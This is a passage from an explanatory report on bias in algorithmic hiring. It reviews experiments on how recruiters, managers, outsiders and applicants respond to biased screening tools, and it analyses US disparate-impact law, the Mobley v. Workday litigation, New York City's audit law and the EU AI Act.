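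Suppose the company with 80 jobs shows its managers the model's ranking of the 200 students. One manager believes the model treated everyone alike. Another suspects it favoured well-off students but invites its picks anyway, because nobody gets into trouble for following the list. A third concludes that the poorer students are less talented. All three send out the same invitations, but only the third has mistaken the effect of an unpaid internship for a personal quality. Applicants and outsiders who hear about the ranking may react in other ways.

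### Recruiters who follow a biased model

The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa worries most about the people who make hiring decisions. In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020), Ajunwa argues that employers adopt automated hiring to remove human bias but sometimes copy and amplify it. Ajunwa's *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons* describes "algorithmic capture", in which people believe that algorithms are fairer and more efficient and also give up human accountability for bad outcomes. A firm that trusts its tool still has a reason to look for errors if a manager must answer for any disparities. A biased tool that screens out thousands of applicants also affects far more people than one biased manager does.

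Ajunwa draws partly on 135 texts about hiring platforms from 1990 to 2006, which she analyzed with Daniel Greene. Vendors advertised their products as a cure for recruiters' bias, but one vendor told customers in its manuals to "clone your best people". The texts are evidence of what vendors wanted employers to believe, but not of whether employers believed it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what people do with a biased tool's advice. (Kyra Wilson is not the Wilson who audited pymetrics.) They recruited 575 people in the United States online, of whom 528 gave usable data. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified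 candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

Participants made their first choice without help. They then saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either matched the average racial preference of three real language models in a screening simulation or reversed it. The severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and nobody from the other. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates.

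| Recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | Participants, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
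| Severely favour the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's when its bias was moderate. When the bias was severe, participants followed the AI slightly less closely. The paper interprets this as people resisting once the bias became obvious, but careless or independent choices could also explain it. If the AI always favours one group, every such choice counts as resistance, whereas under moderate bias they can cancel out.

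The evidence of resistance is better among participants who said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. Severe bias that matched common stereotypes, with White men in the well-paid jobs and other men in the low-paid ones, changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points on average. Severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by about 49 points. These participants seem to have noticed and resisted only the kind of bias they expected. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

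In the same analysis, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them, so complying with the recommendations did not require believing in them. For well-paid jobs, recommendations severely biased against White candidates made these participants about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no advice.

The experiment made it easy to follow the AI, though, because the four qualified candidates were equally good by design. The study doesn't show how often participants would have followed a recommendation for a plainly weaker candidate. The analysis also excluded about a third of the 2,300 choices, some because participants had picked the unqualified candidate and others because an early version of the experiment showed recommendations at the wrong rates.

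As a possible remedy, some participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace bias training. They chose candidates who defied the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

Recruiters at work sometimes override algorithms. Cowgill's screeners disagreed with the algorithm 15% of the time when they knew its choice, less than half as often as when they judged independently. The extra agreement probably helped the company, because the algorithm was finding people who passed their interviews. But a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether recruiters trust the tool, defer to it or have too little time to question it.

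In the Brookings commentary *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson's team argues that rules relying on human review to catch a model's bias fall short because reviewers can't adequately identify and correct it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues add that biased human decisions then become training data for later models. That would reinforce the loop in which recruiters' decisions become labels, but no model in this experiment learned from the participants' choices.

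### Managers who think their firm rewards merit

Telling managers that a system is fair may make them less fair. Castilla and Benard tested this in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (2010), using three experiments with 445 people with managerial experience. Participants read about a fictitious company and recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals for several employees, including a man and a woman who performed equally well. The experimenters varied whether the company's core values stressed merit in evaluation and pay.

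In all three experiments, participants who read that the company was meritocratic gave the man a larger bonus than the equally qualified woman. An earlier field study by Castilla found that women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States got smaller pay rises than White men with the same performance scores, jobs and supervisors. But that company had its merit-pay system before the data began, so Castilla couldn't tell whether the system caused the gap or failed to remove it. The experiments address this by changing only the company's stated values and the employees' gender.

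Castilla and Benard suggest that a meritocratic culture makes managers feel objective, and that people who feel objective check themselves less. In earlier research by Uhlmann and Cohen, people primed to feel objective were more likely to recommend a man over a woman in a hypothetical hiring decision. Castilla and Benard did not test this explanation themselves.

None of these experiments involved an algorithm. Castilla connects their findings to algorithms in an opinion piece, *AI is reinventing hiring*, warning that an algorithm's ranking has an "aura of neutrality". If the same mechanism applies, managers who believe that a tool has ensured fairness should become more biased in the decisions they still make themselves.

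The evidence on that prediction is mixed. Bursell and Roumbanis found more discrimination when people had algorithmic recommendations, while Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found less. The tool's recommendations may matter more than the confidence it inspires. To test Castilla's idea, researchers could give two groups of managers the same scores and tell only one group that the tool measures merit.

### Outsiders who hear about the discrimination

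An algorithm could make a disparity look like a difference in merit. People who see that a company hired few women may reason that the algorithm applied the same rules to everyone, so the women must have been less suitable. If they know that a recruiter made the decision, they can suspect the recruiter of treating women differently.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found evidence for each step. People were less likely to attribute a gender or racial disparity to bias when an algorithm had made the decisions. They believed that algorithms, unlike people, apply rules without regard to individual characteristics, and so are more likely to treat everyone equally. Seeing less bias led them to endorse stereotypes that fuel discrimination and made them less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory. Members of stigmatised groups also saw less bias in algorithmic decisions. Of the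 experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to testing reification.

A larger set of experiments had less worrying results. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies, mostly based on the Amazon case. In a typical one, participants read that a technology company hired almost no women because its first screener, either an algorithm or a personnel specialist, systematically gave them lower ratings. The table shows average answers on scales from 0 to 100.

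| Question | Algorithm | Human | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the screener discriminate? | 80 | 89 | 230 |
| Was the screener objective? | 51 | 25 | 230 |
| Was prejudice the motive? | 54 | 72 | 230 |
| Are you outraged by the screener's discrimination? | 61 | 73 | 770 |
| Are you outraged by the company's hiring practices? | 65 | 60 | 458 |
| Was the hiring process fair? | 18 | 20 | 458 |
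| Is the company liable for intentional discrimination? | 49 | 67 | 225 (all men) |

The differences in outrage at the company and in fairness could easily be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. The gap in outrage at the discrimination itself is 0.42 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium. It was not statistically significant in the first 240 people, so the researchers enlarged the sample. Further studies of race, age and gender discrimination found gaps of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest gap was in the largest sample, 1,503 people in Britain.

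Participants didn't accept the algorithm's ratings as fair. They rated the process 18 out of 100 for fairness and strongly agreed that the algorithm had discriminated. They were less angry mainly because they saw less prejudice behind it, which is a reasonable view of software, and Bigman and colleagues don't call the reaction irrational. The liability rating was lower for a similar reason, since the question was specifically about intentional prejudice.

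Participants were angrier when they could connect the algorithm to prejudiced people. On a seven-point scale, outrage was 5.85 for a human screener and 5.52 for an algorithm with no stated origin. It rose to 5.83 when the programmers worked for a company known as hostile to women, and fell to 4.96 when their company treated women well. This fits what Ajunwa argues about responsibility. People can be as outraged at a program as at a person if they know whom to blame, but they may also excuse a discriminatory program because its makers seem decent.

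In a study of 155 technology workers in Norway, participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and this gap was widest among those who said they knew most about AI. But there was no clear difference between the two cases in how strongly participants wanted the company to apologise, audit itself and try to hire more women.

The company that used an algorithm didn't consistently escape blame either. Before participants learned of any discrimination, they were angrier at the company for using an algorithm (24) than for using a personnel specialist (11). Learning of the discrimination raised their anger less when the company had used an algorithm, and their anger ended at about the same level in both cases. When people compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60), but also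 gave it less credit for gender equality (42 against 51).

Bigman and colleagues also asked participants whether men are statistically better at maths than women. Agreement was about 20 out of 100, both when an algorithm had discriminated and when a person had. This seems to conflict with Bonezzi and Ostinelli's finding that algorithmic disparities lead people to endorse stereotypes. One possible reason is that Bigman's participants read that the screener had systematically marked women down, so they didn't need a stereotype to explain why the company hired so few. People who see only the unequal result have to explain it themselves, and this situation is probably more common because employers seldom announce that their tool discriminates.

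In an online experiment on loans, participants considered identical predictions less fair when they came from a statistical model than when they came from a human analyst, and biased errors tended to widen the gap. People's judgments may also depend on what they compare the algorithm with. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study in which people who had first thought about human bias found AI less problematic. Vendors encourage the same comparison when they advertise their tools as a remedy for recruiters' bias.

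### Applicants

Applicants often distrust automated hiring. Bigman and colleagues cite work by Newman and colleagues showing that people consider hiring decisions by algorithms less fair than those by humans. In experiments using a digital interview, algorithmic decisions also lowered ratings of fairness and made the employer less attractive. But people who had experienced discrimination tended to view these decisions more favourably than people who had not.

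That difference makes sense if applicants compare the algorithm with the recruiters they have met. Pethig and Kroenung (*Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, 2022) point out that women often experience bias from people and may turn to algorithms hoping for a neutral evaluation. In Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment, applicants reported gender discrimination less often after an AI interview than after a human one, although people made the hiring decisions in both cases.

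Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair* reports that applicants also view a hiring algorithm more favorably when they hear it is "blind" to characteristics such as race and gender. But blindness doesn't guarantee fairness. Hiding race and gender from Li and colleagues' exploration model shrank some gaps between groups and created another.

How strongly people object to an algorithm that disadvantages their group depends on how it does so. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) studied racial minorities, women and older adults, using one existing dataset and four experiments covering hiring and other areas such as financial services. Participants reacted more negatively to a company when its algorithm had learned from unrepresentative data or had used proxies for their group. They thought the algorithm was sorting people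 into social categories, much as a prejudiced person would.

They reacted differently when the algorithm relied on statistical classification, which uses factual historical information about a group's members. If Xiao's theory is right, this is concerning, because a company that describes its model as a reflection of the facts may face less opposition than one whose data were obviously incomplete, even if both reject the same applicants.

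### Who thinks the rejected deserved it?

Each set of experiments measured something different.

| Experiments | Did people think the decision was unbiased? | Did they follow it? | Did they think the rejected deserved it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonezzi and Ostinelli | Measured | Not measured | Indirectly, through belief in stereotypes |
| Bigman and colleagues | Measured, along with outrage and liability | Not measured | One question about maths ability |
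| Castilla and Benard | Not measured | No algorithm to follow; measured the managers' own decisions | Not measured |
| Wilson and colleagues | Indirectly, through ratings of the advice's quality | Measured | Not measured |
| Sarial-Abi and Giannetti | Indirectly, through whether the algorithm seemed to categorise people as a human would | Not measured | Not measured |

Belief in a stereotype is an imperfect measure of whether people think an outcome is deserved. Someone may think that women are worse at maths on average and still believe that a particular woman deserved the job, or may reject the stereotype but assume that the women who applied this time happened to be weaker. The experiments also don't measure what applicants themselves conclude. A person who fails ten screenings might blame the software or decide to aim lower, and aiming lower could lead to the reduced investment in training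 that Coate and Loury modelled.

Researchers could test this directly with the internship example by showing managers the same ranking of 200 students and telling some that a model produced it and others that a colleague did. Half of each group would also learn that only well-off students could afford the internship. All the managers would then say how talented the rejected students were and whether those students deserved to lose. If people see a ranking as more legitimate because a model computed it, managers who think a model produced it should judge the rejected students more harshly. If knowing about the internship removes that difference, an explanation printed next to the scores might be enough to prevent the mistake.

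Whether people accept a ranking as fair probably depends on their views of society. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that liberals and racial minorities rated algorithms that favour marginalised groups as positively as fair algorithms, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as negatively as discriminatory ones. The groups disagreed partly because they had different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Managers may therefore disagree about whether correcting a ranking removes bias or adds it.

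### Is a score harder to challenge than a manager?

Castilla argues that people can question a manager's judgement more easily than a data-driven ranking. That may be true for an applicant who receives only a rejection, although a manager's private impression is also hard to challenge. Someone with access to the records can challenge the algorithm more easily than the manager. Ajunwa makes this point in a footnote about Amazon, noting that automation made the gender disparity visible in concrete numbers that discrimination law could potentially address.

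Researchers can also run experiments on models that would be impossible with managers, who can't forget an applicant's race on request or judge the same people again with no memory of the first time. Bommasani and colleagues reran hundreds of pymetrics models on the same applicants, and Li and colleagues removed race from a model and counted who gained.

Numbers may make people more willing to correct a bias as well as better able to find it. The Conversation's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants were more likely to correct biased ratings when the ratings were attributed to an algorithm, because they thought those ratings were more biased. Their corrections made the ratings less biased.

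These participants could see the ratings and were allowed to change them, but applicants can do neither. Recruiters who have four minutes to review five résumés may not think to look for a pattern across hundreds of decisions. An algorithm's bias is easier to contest only if the employer keeps the scores and lets someone with time and authority examine them.

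## Does the law treat an accurate prediction as proof of merit?

US law may require an employer to prove that its hiring criteria relate to the work, but never that the people it hired deserved their jobs. A model that accurately predicts job outcomes is good evidence that the criteria relate to the work, even if managers' prejudice shaped those outcomes. Since 2025, the federal government has tried to relieve employers of most of the burden of proving this relationship.

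The doctrine of disparate impact lets applicants challenge a practice even if nobody intended it to discriminate. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces it to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These excluded far more Black than White applicants, in a state whose segregated schools had given Black pupils a worse education. The company had no evidence that either requirement predicted good work. The Court held that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

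### Three steps, with a biased label

A disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the applicants show a significant disparity, often using the four-fifths rule, and identify the practice that caused it. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs but that it refuses to adopt.

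Suppose an employer wants to screen out applicants who have had a career break, and checks this rule against its 400 current staff. Half of the staff do good work, whatever their sex or career history. Supervisors recognise good work by men every time, but good work by women only 60% of the time.

| | Unbroken career | Career break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 160 | 40 |
| Women | 40 | 160 |
| Do good work | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
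| Rated good by supervisors | 92 (46%) | 68 (34%) |

If applicants have the same career patterns, the rule selects 80% of men and 20% of women, so the women easily establish a disparity. The employer replies that people with unbroken careers get better ratings. The correlation is only 0.12, but chance would produce one that large about one time in seventy. But the rule gives no information about anyone's work, and it predicts ratings only because career breaks are a proxy for being a woman.

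The women might propose a work sample that people grade without knowing whose it is. If it measured good work perfectly, its correlation with the supervisors' biased ratings would be 0.82, far higher than that of the employer's rule. But adding career breaks to the work sample would raise the correlation to 0.83, because the combination predicts both the quality of the work and the supervisors' bias. The employer could then say that the women's alternative is slightly less accurate than a model that also penalises career breaks.

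Barocas and Selbst made the general argument in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). Courts have accepted practices that predict job outcomes, and data mining exists to find such predictors, so the employer will probably pass the second step if the outcome matters for the job. Unless someone can show the correlations are spurious, they wrote, Title VII "would appear to bless" the model's use, even where the correlations reflect past prejudice. The correlation in the example isn't statistically spurious, since it will hold next year if the same supervisors do the rating.

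Correcting a model can also create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court allowed employers to consider fairness while designing a test, so a vendor that corrects a model before anyone applies faces less legal risk than an employer that discards a ranking afterwards.

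### What the validation rules require

Courts and regulators dealt with biased performance ratings long before employers used machine learning. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper company defended its aptitude tests with a study in which supervisors picked the better worker in each pair. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. The study also had a version of the selective-labels problem, because it covered only experienced White workers, mostly in senior jobs, while the company gave the tests to inexperienced applicants, many of whom were Black.

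The federal guidelines of 1978 turned these concerns into rules. An employer whose selection method has an adverse impact should show that scores are related to a measure of performance, normally at the 5% level of statistical significance. It should also examine the measure itself for bias, especially when groups differ on it. In the career-break example, supervisors rate 50% of men and 30% of women as good, so the employer should examine the ratings closely. An investigator who compared people of the same sex would find no relationship between career breaks and ratings.

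Under the guidelines, employers should also keep selection scores from influencing the performance ratings they use to validate those scores. This would stop the outcome loop, in which low scores lead to low ratings. But supervisors can still be biased even if an employer follows the rule.

Statistical significance is easy to reach when an employer has a lot of data. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 is significant, although it explains only 0.04% of the variation in performance. The guidelines therefore call for close review when a method has a large adverse impact and only a weak correlation from a large study. They are more lenient about length of service, which an employer may use as the outcome to predict without a full analysis of the job if it can show that staying matters. An accurate prediction that women will leave sooner could meet this standard, even if women leave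 because managers treat them badly.

The validation rules give judges grounds to reject a biased label, which makes Barocas and Selbst's conclusion less certain. But someone still has to find the bias, and the person with the strongest reason to look is usually a rejected applicant who cannot see the ratings.

### Are algorithms easier to catch?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued more hopefully in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager may not know, or may not admit, why one applicant seemed better than another. With a model, an investigator can find out which outcome its designers chose to predict, which features they gave it and how they trained it, and can change one feature to see how the score changes. An investigator who tested the employer's rule above in this way would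 soon find the weight on career breaks and ask why it was there.

Their argument depends on firms keeping the data and letting investigators see them. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim instead proposed changing the burden of proof. Kim argued that a correlation should not be enough to justify a model with a discriminatory effect, and that employers should have to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful. Under this standard, the employer in the example would have to explain what career breaks have to do with the job.

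Access helps applicants find a biased label, and Kim's standard gives them a better chance in court when they can't find one. Federal policy has since moved away from both proposals.

### A federal order in the name of merit

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give enforcement low priority. According to the order, the threat of lawsuits stops businesses from hiring on "merit and skill" and all but forces them to balance their workforces by race.

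The worry about racial balancing has some basis, because an employer that wants to avoid a lawsuit may find it cheaper to equalise selection rates than to pay for a validation study. But the order also describes disparate impact as a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination, which leaves out the second step, where an employer with a job-related test can defend it. At that step, the employer has to prove that its test is one of the "bona fide job-oriented evaluations" that the order says employers can't use.

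One part of the order is closer to *Griggs*. It requires the Attorney General and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to issue guidance on giving people access to jobs whether or not they went to college. The administration evidently accepts that a credential can exclude people who could do the work.

The EEOC had supported Mobley's case against Workday at an earlier stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the commission cited its own guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software and later deleted that guidance. In February 2026 the commission's chair asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) replied that June that they were not.

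Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the opinion proposes a much narrower doctrine, covering only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Employment practices would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary, and applicants would have to show that an alternative was equally effective. The National Law Review adds that applicants, not employers, would have to prove that a practice was unreasonable.

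On this view, the career-break rule would probably survive. An employer can easily give a plausible reason to prefer continuous experience, and nobody intended to exclude women. The employer would not need to show the correlation with ratings, let alone check that the ratings were fair.

The opinion is open to dispute. The Supreme Court put a similar burden on workers in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), and in response Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to require employers to demonstrate job-relatedness. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders object that the Court has for decades treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible. They also criticise the opinion for relying on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. Another firm, Epstein Becker Green, notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and changes neither the statute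 nor any court ruling.

Other changes would make disparities harder to find or evaluate. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that an official agenda projected the EEOC would rescind its interpretive part of the 1978 guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that the commission has sent the plan to the White House for review. The commission does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their staff, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. Those reports don't cover rejected applicants, so they were never enough to audit a hiring model, but they do show outsiders the racial and sex makeup of the staff.

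### What the court has decided in Mobley v. Workday

Applicants can still sue without the government's help, which makes Mobley's case an important test. Judge Rita Lin has let much of it proceed, but her rulings so far have mostly concerned what the plaintiffs may try to prove. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that when a defendant asks to have a case dismissed, the judge decides whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if everything in the complaint were true.

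In her July ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Lin found it plausible that Workday's software caused a disparity. Mobley cited the number of his rejections, including one that came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He also alleged that the tools had learned from biased data. Lin found further support in research on biased algorithms and in Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. This was enough for the case to continue, but it is not evidence of how Workday's own models work. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no specific facts suggesting intent.

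In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) sets out two allegations that closely resemble parts of the Inevitability claim. One is that algorithms supplied through Workday learn only from a company's existing employees. The other is that a tool detects which protected groups an employer disfavours and recommends fewer of their members, which would create a self-reinforcing loop.

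| Allegation | Workday's position | Position in court by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tools learned from biased data about existing staff | Disputes it | Plausible enough to proceed, with no finding on whether it is true |
| A tool learns to recommend fewer people from groups an employer disfavours | Says the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI | No finding |
| Workday acted as the employers' agent | Says its customers make the decisions | Plausible enough to proceed |
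| Workday meant to discriminate by race and age | Denies it | Dismissed in 2024 |
| The software scored, sorted, ranked or screened the people who joined the age claim | Says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority | Hearing due on 9 March 2027 |

In 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age, HR Dive reports. In June she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs its screening from its headquarters there. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software can treat signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age question.

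Kleinberg and colleagues' condition has not been met in this case. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. But according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs can't see them. The plaintiffs could still calculate selection rates if they had the right records. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over do not include applicants' ages.

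Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. Equal rejection rates in the two groups would be good evidence that the features had little effect. But the comparison relies on the accounts of people who joined the lawsuit, so it can't establish those rates.

The court has not yet reached the question of merit, so nobody has had to prove that a good match between a résumé and a job posting predicts good work. If the age claim gets that far, the defence will be easier than under Title VII, because under federal age law the defendant only has to show a reasonable factor other than age.

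### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement. An independent auditor must calculate selection rates by sex and race no more than a year before the tool is used, and the employer must publish a summary. For tools that give scores, the auditor can instead compare the share of each group scoring above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require evidence that the tool predicts performance. The employer in the example could publish a ratio of 0.25 and keep its rule, but would still risk a lawsuit under other laws.

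The city's rules let an audit combine data from several employers. An employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rules also don't require a separate figure for each job, so an audit can produce a reassuring average, like the pooled 0.90 for pymetrics, while some positions have large gaps.

Enforcement has also been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day and a critical audit by the state comptroller in December 2025. The city had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

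### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 explicitly addresses feedback loops. It classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk because, according to its preamble, such systems "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination". Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and to take steps against them. Under Article 15, providers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs.

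A hiring vendor that trains a new model every year instead of updating the old one might argue that Article 15 doesn't apply. Article 10 would probably still cover the new model if its training data included people the old one had recommended. But neither article includes a test for whether a performance rating is fair, and providers of hiring systems can generally assess their own compliance.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but appear to have been postponed. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new start date of 2 December 2027 for this class of system. The delay still had to be formally adopted before the original date.

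Under existing EU equality law, if a neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The European Court of Justice has also been unusually sceptical of biased measures of merit. *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish case about pay, concerned an employer that paid more for better work. The court said that if this criterion systematically disadvantaged women, the employer must have misapplied it, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. A court that took the same approach to hiring would treat the gap in the supervisors' ratings as a reason to distrust the ratings.

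### What an employer has to prove

Each of these systems would treat the career-break rule differently. The last column is a prediction, since no court has decided such a case about a learned model.

| Rules | Who must show what | Would the career-break rule survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII, as written in 1991 | After applicants show a disparity, the employer proves that the rule is job-related and necessary | Perhaps, unless someone exposes the bias in the ratings |
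| Title VII, as the Justice Department reads it | Applicants prove that the rule is irrational or arbitrary, or that an equally effective alternative exists | Probably |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer publishes an independent audit of selection rates | Yes |
| EU equality law | After applicants show a disadvantage, the employer proves that the rule is appropriate and necessary | Probably not, if the court examines the ratings |
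| EU AI Act, once its hiring duties apply | The provider documents that it looked for bias in the data and acted on it | Not if the provider examines the ratings properly |

The company that hired the 80 former interns could defend itself much more easily, because its model predicts success accurately. Poorer students have no claim under Title VII, which doesn't cover income. If most of them were Black, they could show a disparity, but the company would answer that former interns succeed more often. The students could not win merely by proving that they never had a fair chance to do the internship, but they could win by proposing an equally good alternative, such as a short training course.
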